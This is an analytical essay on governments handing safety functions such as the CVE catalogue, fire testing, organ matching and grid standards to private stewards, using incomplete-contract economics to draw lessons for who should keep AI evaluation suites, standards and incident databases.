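# Private stewardship of public safety institutions, and its lessons for AI tests, standards and incident records

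## What it means to hand a safety function to a private steward

Companies, nonprofits and associations of interested parties do much of the technical work that public safety depends on. They test building materials, match donor organs to patients, coordinate the internet's domain name system and keep records of incidents. In many cases, a government once did or funded this work, then handed it over.

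One such function is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a worldwide catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs it. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the program's board that the federal contract behind the catalogue would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that existing entries would stay online but no new ones would be added. Late that night the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds the program, extended the contract by 11 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). By the time the agency announced the extension, some board members had said they would break away and continue the catalogue under a new body, the CVE Foundation.

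The alarm came from the terms on which the government had handed the work to MITRE, not from the quality of MITRE's data. Such terms vary widely across functions.

### Terms

A steward is a non-governmental body that runs a technical function on which public safety depends. A hand-over occurs when a government passes such a function to a steward by contract, statute, sale, open release or simple withdrawal. The steward then has custody: it holds and maintains the data, text, code and name that make up the function. The name matters because anyone can copy the CVE list, but a copy is of little use unless security teams everywhere agree to quote its numbers.

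Governments seldom give up all control of a safety function when they hand it to a private steward. The powers they keep, called retained powers, can include approving the steward's rules, inspecting its work, replacing it or taking the function back.

Durability means that the function continues at usable quality through changes of funder, leadership and politics. Capture means that the steward's decisions shift towards the interests of those it judges or those who pay it. Legitimacy means that the steward's right to decide is recognised in law and accepted by the people affected. A steward can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an industry may keep a testing house in business for decades because its testing is lenient. The same criteria apply to public custody, since a ministry can also drop a function, favour an industry or lose the trust of the people it serves.

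### Five forms of hand-over

The US government delegates the CVE catalogue to MITRE by contract, and no government office has ever compiled the list with its own staff. The government controls the catalogue through funding and the contract. Its strongest lever over MITRE is the power to let the contract lapse, and that possibility caused widespread alarm in 2025. The arrangement has since become more secure. In March 2026, Brumfield reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) described a proposal to write CISA's role into law in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. Two older American hand-overs also began as agreements with the federal government. In 1986, the United Network for Organ Sharing won the contract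 to run the national system for matching organs to patients, and in 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) took on the coordination of internet names.

A statute can give a steward authority over people who never agreed to it, which a contract cannot do. In 2020 Congress set up a single national scheme to regulate doping, medication and racetrack safety in thoroughbred racing. It put a new private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of developing the rules, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission, according to a ruling on the scheme by the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court. The industry funds the authority through a levy, a payment to a steward that the law makes compulsory. The scheme is relevant here because its opponents have repeatedly challenged private rule-making in court.

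In a sale or spin-off, the laboratories, staff and reputation leave government together. The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was Britain's national centre for building science for some 80 years until the government privatised it in 1997. Inside Housing noted that it has since had to earn its income by winning commercial clients and bidding for government research contracts. BRE also carried out key fire tests on insulation products that builders later used on Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. In a passage that The Construction Index reprinted, the public inquiry into the fire observed that BRE "held a trusted position within the construction industry". BRE had earned much of that trust while it was still a public body.

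Open release works differently, because the government lets others take on the function while continuing to perform it. In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published the source code of Inspect, its software for running and scoring such tests. In the UK government's announcement, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said he hoped other safety institutes, research organisations and universities would build on it. More than 240 people have since contributed to the code, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. An open licence does not settle who has to maintain the software. The institute is still listed as the author of *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, released in September 2026, while the AI company Anthropic lists Inspect among the tools of Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder created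 the software.

Rescue differs from the other arrangements because the government transfers nothing and the steward appoints itself. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) used to keep a database of weather and climate disasters that had each cost the United States at least a billion dollars. It stopped work on the database in May 2025, and Climate Central (2025), a non-profit research group, revived it in October. Climate Central had hired Adam Smith, the economist who led the project at NOAA, and kept the method. The official list ends with 2024 and the new one continues from 2025, ABC 17 News (2025) reported, so the record has no gap, although the public went five months without updates. Dismissed staff from the government's climate information site, climate.gov, similarly relaunched it as climate.us with help from several non-profits, according to Good Morning America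 (2025). A rescuer of this kind has no obligations to the government, and the government retains no powers over it.

Real cases mix these forms. Within about two years, Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests that run on Inspect, has had a maintenance contract, a change of custodian and an open licence that lets anyone use it. Bailey, who headed its technology and standards work, explained that Arcadia Impact maintained it under contract to the UK institute. Arcadia Impact once appealed for $50,000 in bridge funding to keep the collection going. The notes to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) show that another London non-profit had become the maintainer by November 2026.

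None of this covers private bodies that were never public. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, developed outside government, so no ministry can take its work back. Petri, a set of tests for tendencies such as deception and sycophancy in AI models, is closer to a public hand-over. Anthropic built it, used it on its own models and gave it to Meridian Labs in 2026 so that people would see the results as neutral. But the giver was one of the firms under test rather than a government. The difference mostly affects legitimacy. MITRE can point to a contract and the racing authority to an act of Congress, whereas METR and Meridian Labs have to rely on their reputations and on AI companies' willingness to cooperate.

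### What can be observed

A catalogue can stay online while it falls behind, so the size of its backlog and the accuracy of its new entries are better measures of whether it remains usable than its years of unbroken service. The CVE catalogue has run without interruption since 1999. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that more than 67,000 new entries had appeared by mid-September 2026, with 96,000 forecast for the year, and that AI tools that find flaws faster account for much of the rise. CISA has responded with a plan to improve the quality of the records. Outside experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to measure any improvement, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026).

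The easiest way to check a private steward for capture by industry is to look up who pays for it, and the next easiest is to look up who sits on its board. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August list people from GitHub, F5 and Black Duck Software alongside officials from CISA and staff from MITRE. Many of the organisations with authority to assign CVE numbers also belong to software vendors, who may be numbering the flaws in their own products. These roles give the industry a way to influence the program, but they are not evidence that anyone has used it to distort a decision. There are also good reasons to include people who know the products.

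The pattern of errors is better evidence. A merely careless testing house will pass some bad products and fail some good ones. If nearly all its mistakes help the clients who pay it, carelessness is no longer a good explanation. This is also the evidence that outsiders can least often get, because somebody has to repeat the tests or read the internal correspondence. In BRE's case, that took a public inquiry.

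Disputes over the legitimacy of private stewards can reach the courts. Under the American private nondelegation doctrine, the government may not give a private body governmental authority without supervision (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026). In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit found the racing authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit*, 2026). The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, had twice rejected the same challenge. Opponents of the law who lost there have asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the government filed its answer in August (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, 2026). Berry (2026) raises a separate objection in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, arguing that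 if Congress gives a private entity government power, its directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers.

Courts decide only whether a steward is lawful, and the people affected show whether they accept it by what they do when they have a choice. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, voluntarily dropped its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. Rival bodies can suggest that a steward is not accepted, depending on what the rivals object to. The CVE Foundation appeared during the CVE scare, and The Stack reported that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre also launched a decentralised numbering scheme. But in its announcement the Foundation objected to dependence on "a single government sponsor", which is a complaint about the arrangement with Washington and hardly one about MITRE.

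### The main cases

| Function | Steward | Date | Form | Payer | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of software flaws (CVE) | MITRE | 1999 | Contract | US government, through CISA | Looming expiry removed in 2026; record volume of entries |
| Organ matching, United States | United Network for Organ Sharing | 1986 | Contract | Mainly fees from transplant hospitals | A 2023 law allows several contractors |
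| Internet names | ICANN | 1998 | Contract, until 2016 | Fees from sellers of domain names | No US government contract since 2016 |
| Thoroughbred racing safety | Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority | 2020 | Statute | Levy on the industry | Appeals courts disagree about its enforcement powers |
| Building research and fire tests, Britain | BRE | 1997 | Sale | Commercial clients; government research contracts | Heavily criticised by the Grenfell inquiry |
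| Software for AI tests (Inspect) | Shared between the UK institute and outside developers | 2024 | Open release | UK government at the outset | In wide use; new release in September 2026 |
| Collection of AI tests (Inspect Evals) | Generality Labs, earlier Arcadia Impact | 2024 | Open release and contract | UK institute; grants | New maintainer; new release in November 2026 |
| Billion-dollar disaster database | Climate Central | 2025 | Rescue | The non-profit itself | 431 disasters on record by March 2026 |

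The count of disasters comes from Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, which covers events since 1980.

### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few for statistics, and they differ in almost everything besides the form of hand-over, including country, decade, industry and the sums at stake. Their ages also vary widely. ICANN has lasted through several American administrations, while Climate Central has had its database for little more than a year, too short a time to judge durability.

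Failures are also much better documented than successes. The public knows how BRE ran its fire tests because 72 people died and an inquiry went through the files. Nobody has the same reason to examine the files of a testing house that has done honest work since the 1990s, or of a dishonest one that has avoided disaster by luck. For database rescues, the successes are easier to find, because a list of stewards leaves out the databases that disappeared when a government lost interest and nobody saved them.

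The hardest gap in the evidence to fill is what CVE would look like had a federal agency run it from the start, which nobody can observe. The nearest comparison is the National Vulnerability Database, a government-run companion that adds analysis to CVE entries. The Stack wrote in April 2025 that the database was arguably in a worse crisis than CVE. That counts against assuming that public custody would have been safer, but it proves little more, because the two do different jobs and the many flaws that AI is now finding would strain any custodian. With BRE, one can compare the years before and after 1997, but building materials and fire regulations were changing over the same period. Governments also tend to sell what can support itself commercially and contract for what cannot, so some of the difference between a sold laboratory and a contracted catalogue existed before either left public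 hands.

### Three things that AI governance needs kept

AI governance has three functions of its own that somebody will have to look after for decades. An evaluation suite is a maintained set of tests for AI models, together with the software that runs and scores them. It may include held-out tests, whose questions stay secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. A safety standard is an agreed text on what developers should do, measure or document to keep a system's risks acceptable, and it becomes outdated unless someone with recognised authority revises it. An incident database is a lasting record of failures, each with its own identifier. One such database, the AI Incident Database, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues,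 2026).

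## Why some duties cannot be secured by contract

Whoever keeps an evaluation suite, a standard or an incident database will probably work under an agreement, and its drafters cannot foresee everything the keeper will have to decide. A contract with a fire laboratory can fix the furnace temperature, the size of the sample and the date of the report. A clause that obliges an engineer to be curious about a sample that burns oddly is much harder to write, and proving in court that the engineer was not curious enough is harder still. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract.

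Someone has to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and the economist Oliver Hart shared a Nobel prize for his work on who that should be. His prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), calls this power a residual control right and treats it as what ownership means. Hart's example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. If the contract does not mention ash, the mine may deliver coal full of it, and the plant, with no other mine nearby, has to pay heavily for cleaner coal. The plant's owner can avoid this by buying the mine, but the mine's manager then needs permission to try new ideas and has less reason to come up with them.

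A government's retained powers, such as a right to inspect the steward, are written down. Residual control covers whatever is left after both sides have written down all they can, and under a fixed-term contract the steward usually holds it until the term ends. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) makes no distinction between owning a facility and having the right to run it for a set number of years, so its argument applies to a contractor such as MITRE as well as to a laboratory that a government has sold.

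### What prison contracts leave out

Hart and his co-authors tested their ideas on American private prisons, where contracts were long and detailed. Many contracts drew on the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons, 38 of which were mandatory. The standards covered the number of meals, the calories and the hours between meals. Their guidance on force was little more than that guards should use it as a last resort, for purposes such as self-defence and preventing escapes. They required 120 hours of training in a guard's first year but specified little about the quality of the training or the guard.

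A contractor can save money in those gaps. A Tennessee state evaluation compared one private prison with two public ones over 15 months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 in the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state still rated all three highly and noted that they might have reported incidents differently. With only three prisons, the comparison is suggestive at best.

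ESMOR won the contract to run a detention centre in New Jersey partly by assuming low wages, and the contract allowed it to hire guards whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses. ESMOR also breached the contract by giving its guards less training than the terms required, and the immigration service did too little about it. A riot broke out at the centre in June 1995. Better drafting might have dealt with the hiring, but it would not have fixed the training, because the immigration service was not enforcing the terms it already had.

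### The model

Hart and colleagues compare a manager who owns a facility with one who runs it as a government employee. In both cases a contract fixes a basic service and its price. The manager can then put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The benefit to society is

B = B0 − b(e) + β(i)

and the cost of the service, which falls on the manager, is

C = C0 − c(e)

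Here c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the quality lost in saving it, and β(i) is the value of the improvements minus what they cost to provide. A unit of effort costs the manager one unit, and neither kind of effort breaches the contract. Both sides can observe all of this, but neither can prove it to a court. Leaving aside the constants B0 and C0, society does best when the manager chooses *e* and *i* to maximise

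c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, keeping all of the savings, c(e), while the government bears all of the resulting loss in quality, b(e). But the owner is paid extra for an improvement only if the government agrees. The model assumes that the two sides split the gain from such a deal, β(i), equally, so the owner maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The two sides therefore bargain over savings net of the damage they do, which gives the manager a reason to care about b(e). But the government can replace the manager and still get part of the value of the manager's ideas. Only a share λ of the net gain, between 0 and 1, depends on the manager staying. The manager gets half of that share, and so maximises (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

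Setting the derivatives to zero gives the conditions below. Here c′(e) is the extra saving from a little more effort, and b′ and β′ are the corresponding changes in b and β.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

The private owner cuts costs too much and does too little to improve quality. The public manager does too little to cut costs or improve quality, and improves quality less than the private owner does unless the government can get none of the gain without that manager (λ = 1). Costs are always lower under private ownership. Quality can be higher or lower, depending on whether the owner's greater effort on improvements makes up for the damage from cost cutting.

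### A worked example

Suppose c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5. In the mild case, cutting costs does moderate damage, with b = 2√e. In the severe case, b = 3.8√e, so quality losses cancel nearly all of the money saved. The surplus is what society gains or loses compared with the basic service.

| | Effort on quality (both cases) | Cost-cutting effort, mild | Surplus, mild | Cost-cutting effort, severe | Surplus, severe |
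|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
| Private owner | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −0.6 |
| Public manager | 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.19 | 0.0006 | 1.75 |

(The 1997 paper assumes that damage grows at least in proportion to effort. The square roots here break that assumption, but c − b still flattens out as effort rises, so the conditions still pick out the best choices.)

Private running does better than public running when the damage from cost-cutting is mild, and worse when it is severe. The private owner behaves the same way in both cases, spending 4 units of effort to save 8, because the damage falls on somebody else. In the mild case the damage is 4, so society breaks even on the cost-cutting and keeps the 3 units that the owner's improvements are worth. In the severe case the damage is 7.6, so society loses 3.6 on the cost-cutting, more than the improvements bring in.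 The public manager attempts little in either case, and most of the value of public running comes from a small amount of work on quality. But the manager almost stops cutting costs when the damage becomes severe, which avoids the large loss.

With these curves, public running does better than private running once each unit of money saved destroys about 0.63 units of quality. The result also depends heavily on λ. If λ were above about 0.74 instead of 0.5, public running would do better in the mild case too. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* criticises the 1997 model for assuming that public managers are easier to replace than private ones. It instead attributes public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control and to softer limits on their budgets. Either way, a public laboratory may have stronger incentives than a typical government office is thought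 to have if the government can hardly do without its specialists.

Hart and his co-authors used the same reasoning to conclude that refuse collection suits private firms, because cheap labour does little harm to the service. They concluded that weapons production does too, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and test whether it does. They thought foreign policy should stay inside government, because the government changes its mind too often to renegotiate with a contractor each time.

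### When the steward cares about the work

The private manager in that model cares only about money. In *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, Besley and Ghatak (2001) asked what happens when both parties value the service itself. They use "public good" to mean a good that benefits both parties whether or not they help run it.

The opening example is a school. A government can invest 2 to improve it, and values the improvement at 1. A non-profit values the improvement at 5 and has money, but does not know how to make it. The two cannot sign a contract on the investment, so they bargain after the government has invested.

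If the government owns the school, it will finish the improvement even if the talks fail, because by then finishing is worth 1 to it and stopping is worth nothing. The non-profit will get its benefit of 5 anyway, so it has no reason to pay. The government foresees this and does not invest.

If the non-profit owns the school, neither side gets anything unless they agree, because the non-profit cannot finish the work alone and the government has no right to. They split the total value of 6 equally. The government invests because its share of 3 is more than the 2 it has to spend. The improvement happens only when the party that cares more owns the school, even though the other party does all the investing.

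The general result covers investment by both sides. Let θG and θN be the values that the government and the non-profit place on the service. V is the output if they work together, and F is the smaller output if talks fail and the owner carries on alone. The government's payoff, after bargaining and after its investment *y*, is

½[(θG + θN)V + (θG − θN)F] − y

If the non-profit cares more, the second term is negative, so the government loses bargaining power when its investment raises F. Its investment raises F less when the non-profit is the owner, because the government takes some of its know-how with it if the talks fail. The government therefore invests more under non-profit ownership. The term has the opposite sign for the non-profit, which also invests more as the owner. Both still invest less than would be ideal.

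This argument can favour a non-profit steward, because a government has many other concerns while a non-profit may exist for one purpose. But it depends on how much each party values the service, not on the non-profit's tax status. If the government values the service more, it should be the owner even when the non-profit has all the expertise. Nobody can observe these values directly, and every candidate for a contract will claim to value the service highly.

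The example assumes that the non-profit, as owner, cannot easily give the school back. If it could, it would return the school once the government had invested and collect its 5 without paying, so the government would have no reason to invest. The example also assumes that the non-profit has the cash to pay the government 2. A non-profit with no money could offer nothing beyond the 1 that the government already gets from the improvement, and the government would not spend 2 for that. Many small stewards are closer to this position. Arcadia Impact, for example, had to appeal for bridge funding and could not have paid a government to take part.

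Besley and Ghatak also found exceptions to the result. Joint ownership can work better when the party that cares less about the service makes by far the more important investment. Strong disagreement about how to run the service can also overturn the result. For example, a non-profit may value a school highly but discourage the government from investing in it by running it along religious lines.

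### Non-profit owners

Non-profit status might also help by weakening financial incentives. In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that founders choose it to commit themselves to these weaker incentives, which reassures donors and customers that nobody will later exploit their trust for profit. *Thanks for nothing?* (2010) places this among theories that treat non-profit status as a second-best solution when contracts fail. According to SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, the status is worth having when looser cost control does less harm than the temptation to skimp on quality would. Hart adds that a non-profit can still spend its savings on higher salaries, so some of that temptation remains.

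The worked example shows why weak incentives are not enough. Suppose a non-profit manager can enjoy only half of any money the organisation gains. In the severe case, cost-cutting effort falls from 4 to 1, which helps. But the manager also gains less from improvements, so effort on quality falls from 1 to 0.25. The surplus is 0.95, well above the private owner's −0.6 but below the public manager's 1.75. If the manager keeps quality effort at 1 out of conviction, the surplus rises to 2.2, higher than either. The non-profit is the best steward here only if its manager cares about the work, which charitable status does not guarantee.

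### Competition and reputation

Competition can secure much of the quality that a contract cannot. If customers can judge quality and choose freely among suppliers, a private owner who cuts quality has to accept a lower price, and in the ideal case private supply reaches the social optimum. Hart and his co-authors thought this might work for schools but less well for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has skimped on their care.

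Whether competition helps also depends on who chooses. Letting convicts choose their own prison would, they noted, reward prisons that tolerated gangs and drugs and perhaps made escape easy. A similar problem arises when manufacturers choose the laboratory that tests their products. They may be excellent judges of a laboratory, but they may be looking for one that will pass their products. Competition would help more if insurers or future occupants chose the laboratory, provided that they could tell a careful test from a careless one.

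The 1997 model covers a single contract and so leaves out reputation. A steward that hopes for renewal has a reason to behave well even on matters the contract does not cover, as long as its client eventually finds out how it behaved. This incentive works against an unreliable website but much less well against a faulty fire test, because a building may stand for decades before a fire exposes the mistake, by which time the people who made it may have retired. The model assumes that the government can see quality falling, even if it cannot prove it. If the government cannot see the decline, reputation and renegotiation are both much less effective.

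In later work, Hart and John Moore suggested that people who feel badly treated do worse work while staying within the letter of a contract. In laboratory experiments by Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder, students playing sellers often did this, at some cost to themselves, when the buyer had discretion over the price, but rarely when the contract had fixed the price in advance. A government that keeps wide discretion over a steward's pay may therefore get grudging work. As a possible remedy, Frydlinger and Hart (2024), in *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, propose writing norms such as fairness and integrity into the contract as guiding principles. In an earlier summary, Frydlinger and Hart (2023) listed successful uses by pairs of companies, including Telia and Veolia, but said that much more work was needed to learn how widely the idea applies. Firms that want to go on doing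 business have good reasons to follow such principles, but a testing body that has to fail its clients' products is under more strain.

### If the government does not care enough

Hart and his co-authors first assume that the government wants what society wants, then drop that assumption. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a private owner can pay a larger bribe for the contract than a replaceable public manager can pay for a job. A politician who uses public jobs to win votes will privatise too little. Lazy officials also weaken the case for contracting out, since a bad contract ties the government to its mistakes.

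An indifferent government does damage under either arrangement. If the government in the worked example values quality at half its true worth, the surplus in the severe case falls from 1.75 to about 0.92 under public running, and from −0.6 to −1.85 under private running. Public running is still better, but it loses almost half its value because the government is the only buyer of improvements and now offers less for them. Besley and Ghatak's argument is most useful here, because a party that values the service more than the government does can improve matters by owning it. They also warn that an overzealous non-profit may provide more of a service than society wants.

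Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a deeper theoretical problem for this approach by showing that, in principle, contracts can make ownership unnecessary. A seller would have to state its cost, the buyer could challenge the figure, and a heavy fine together with a carefully chosen test offer would make lying unprofitable. Hart replied that he knew of no real contract that works this way, and concluded that people are not as rational as the standard theory requires. He also admitted that economists had no workable, broadly accepted theory of incomplete contracts. Contracts do have gaps, as the prisons show, but the exact numbers in the models depend on convenient assumptions, such as an equal split of every gain.

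### A laboratory and a catalogue

Under the 1997 model, some parts of a test laboratory's work are safer to contract out than others. A private contractor can take furnace readings and calibrate instruments, because another laboratory can repeat the measurements and expose bad ones. It is riskier to contract out the judgements around the test, such as whether a sample matches what builders will install or whether an odd result needs a second look. Skimping on these saves money but may do harm nearly as large as the savings, as in the model's severe case. The model therefore supports keeping such judgements inside government, but when Britain privatised BRE, everyday control over them passed out of government along with the laboratories. Public control also has a drawback, because new materials need new tests and the model predicts that public managers will be slow to develop them.

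Under the model, the case for contracting is much stronger for a catalogue such as CVE. A government can write down deadlines, formats and acceptable error rates, and anyone can check a published entry. A private steward also has more reason to find faster methods, which matters when the number of flaws is rising steeply. Some choices remain hard to specify, such as which entries to deal with first when there is a backlog. The model also assumes a long-term contract, because a steward will not invest in something only one client wants without some assurance that the client will stay. MITRE's stopgap extension in 2025 offered little such assurance.

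In Besley and Ghatak's model, who should own a service provider depends on how much of the service is a public good. A laboratory sells certificates to individual manufacturers and keeps whatever it saves on costs, so part of its work is a private business. If that part dominates, whoever makes the key investment should own the laboratory, and that may well be a commercial firm. If public safety dominates, the party that values safety most should own it. A firm with no interest in safety beyond its fees should own the laboratory only if its expertise matters far more than anything the other party contributes.

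Under this model, the party that values a public catalogue most should own it, because the catalogue is close to a pure public good. That party may be a non-profit, and its ownership should lead the government to contribute more. The billion-dollar disaster database fits only the first part of this prediction, because it passed to an organisation that valued it more only after NOAA had stopped work on it. In the model, the parties settle ownership at the start so that the government will invest.

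The models differ most clearly on whether a commercial firm should run a catalogue under a tight contract. Under the 1997 model, there is little wrong with this. Under Besley and Ghatak's, the owner should be a body that cares about the catalogue itself, unless the firm's skills are exceptional. CVE doesn't show which model is right, because MITRE is a non-profit that runs it under contract, which is consistent with both.

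## The powers governments keep: approval, replacement and return

The powers governments keep differ in strength. A veto over a steward's rules affects one decision at a time, replacing the steward changes who makes the decisions, and returning the institution to government ends private custody. But even a strong legal power can be useless in practice. For more than three decades, the United States had the right to replace the contractor that matched its donor organs, but never used it.

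### Approval: the electricity grid

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. One cause was that an Ohio utility had let trees grow into its power lines. An association that utilities had founded in 1968 wrote rules on such hazards, but nobody could punish a utility for ignoring them.

Congress made grid standards binding in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. It left the drafting to a private body and gave the final decision to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. In 2006 FERC chose the old association to draft the standards, and it became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The first binding standards took effect in June 2007.

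A team of industry specialists drafts each standard, and utilities, large customers and other interested groups vote on it. A standard with about two-thirds support goes to NERC's board, whose members must be independent of the industry. FERC then decides whether the standard is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". By law, FERC must give weight to NERC's technical judgement, but not to its view of how a standard affects competition. FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but cannot rewrite it. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem.

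FERC has used these powers often. In 2007 it approved 83 of the first 107 standards and told NERC to improve 56 of those 83. After gunmen damaged a substation near San Jose, California, in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security. NERC delivered it on time. FERC approved the standard in November 2014 but ordered NERC to remove the word "widespread", because the word might have let utilities leave important sites unprotected.

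The industry vote was a weak point, because utilities could reject a standard that FERC had ordered. FERC objected in 2010, and NERC changed its rules to let its board overrule a failed vote in such cases. The board first used the rule in 2024, for a standard on how solar, wind and battery plants should behave during grid disturbances.

The power to veto a standard does not help when nobody has written one. In February 2011 cold weather shut down power plants in Texas and the South-west, and staff from FERC and NERC recommended ways to stop plants freezing. NERC issued voluntary guidance. FERC could have ordered a binding standard at any time in the next ten years, but did not. Plants in Texas froze again in February 2021, in a storm to which the state attributed 246 deaths. FERC approved the first binding standards on preparing for cold that August.

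### Approval in court: horse racing

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority also drafts rules for approval by the federal agency that supervises it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which usually works on consumer protection and competition. The authority has spent most of its existence in court over the private nondelegation doctrine.

Two Supreme Court cases about coal did much to shape the doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The justices objected to letting some firms regulate their competitors. Congress then passed a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards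 worked under the commission's authority. A private body may therefore help govern an industry as long as the government has the final say.

Courts disagree about how much control the government must keep. Under the original 2020 racing law, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise, and could only recommend changes. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that the law was unconstitutional because it left the policy choices to the authority. Three weeks later the FTC rejected the authority's proposed anti-doping rules, citing the legal uncertainty. At the end of December Congress amended the law to let the FTC cancel, add to or change the authority's rules. The FTC approved the anti-doping rules the following March.

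The amendment satisfied the Sixth Circuit. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit agreed that it had fixed the problem with rule-making, but objected to the enforcement scheme. The authority could investigate people, demand documents, bring charges and impose penalties, and the FTC could review a case only after the authority had imposed a penalty. The Sixth Circuit accepted this because the FTC could reconsider any penalty from scratch and could use its new rule-making power to require earlier checks. The Fifth Circuit replied, in effect, that being able to change the scheme did not give the FTC control over enforcement under the existing one.

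In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal telephone subsidy that relied on a private company for financial forecasts, because the government made the final decisions. It then told the lower courts to reconsider their rulings on the authority. But the Fifth Circuit again ruled against the authority's enforcement powers in June 2026. That ruling is binding precedent in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, while the Sixth Circuit's more favourable view applies in Kentucky, where the Kentucky Derby is run. Opponents have asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

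The grid arrangement is probably legally safer, although FERC has less power over the wording of NERC's standards than the FTC now has over racing rules. FERC has always judged standards on their merits, reviews NERC's penalties before they take effect, and can bring enforcement cases itself. The comparison suggests that a steward's power to impose penalties needs closer supervision than its power to write rules.

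Firms can also ask the government to investigate the steward that regulates them. Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, asked the FTC in 2026 to review the racing authority's governance, transparency and technology controls, according to *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026). Such a request may expose real faults or may be a way to pressure the regulator, and the FTC needs to know enough about racing to tell which.

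### Replacement: the transplant network

More than 100,000 Americans were waiting for an organ in May 2025, and an average of 13 die waiting each day, according to *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network keeps the waiting list and sets the rules on who is offered an organ first. Its members include transplant hospitals and the 55 regional non-profits that recover organs from donors. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the federal health department, oversees the network.

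From 1986 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) paid one contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), to run the national organ transplant network. The same people sat on the boards of UNOS and the network, so the contractor's directors also governed the public function it served.

In August 2022, after a long investigation, the Senate Finance Committee reported that 249 transplant recipients had developed diseases from the organs of 211 donors between January 2008 and September 2015, and that 70 of those recipients had died, according to The Hill's *Senate review blames deaths, illnesses on mistakes in organ transplant screening*. The committee also counted more than 1,100 complaints about the system between 2010 and 2020, and blamed UNOS for failures that had wasted usable organs.

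Surgeons carried out more than 200,000 transplants in the period the disease figures cover, so fewer than one recipient in 800 was affected. Some infections and cancers are impossible to detect in the few hours before a transplant, so the total includes cases in which nobody made a mistake. The committee's stronger criticism was that UNOS had seldom imposed serious consequences on organisations that repeatedly performed badly.

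UNOS's chief executive, Brian Shepard, responded at a hearing on 3 August (Shepard, 2022, *Testimony of Brian Shepard*). He noted that the country's annual transplants had passed 41,000 for the first time in 2021, after years of growth. He argued that UNOS was not a regulator because a federal agency had the power to regulate hospitals and organ recovery organisations. He defended confidential reviews by fellow professionals, saying hospitals would report fewer problems if the findings became public. He also said that UNOS's computer system had remained secure despite more than 3 million hacking attempts a day.

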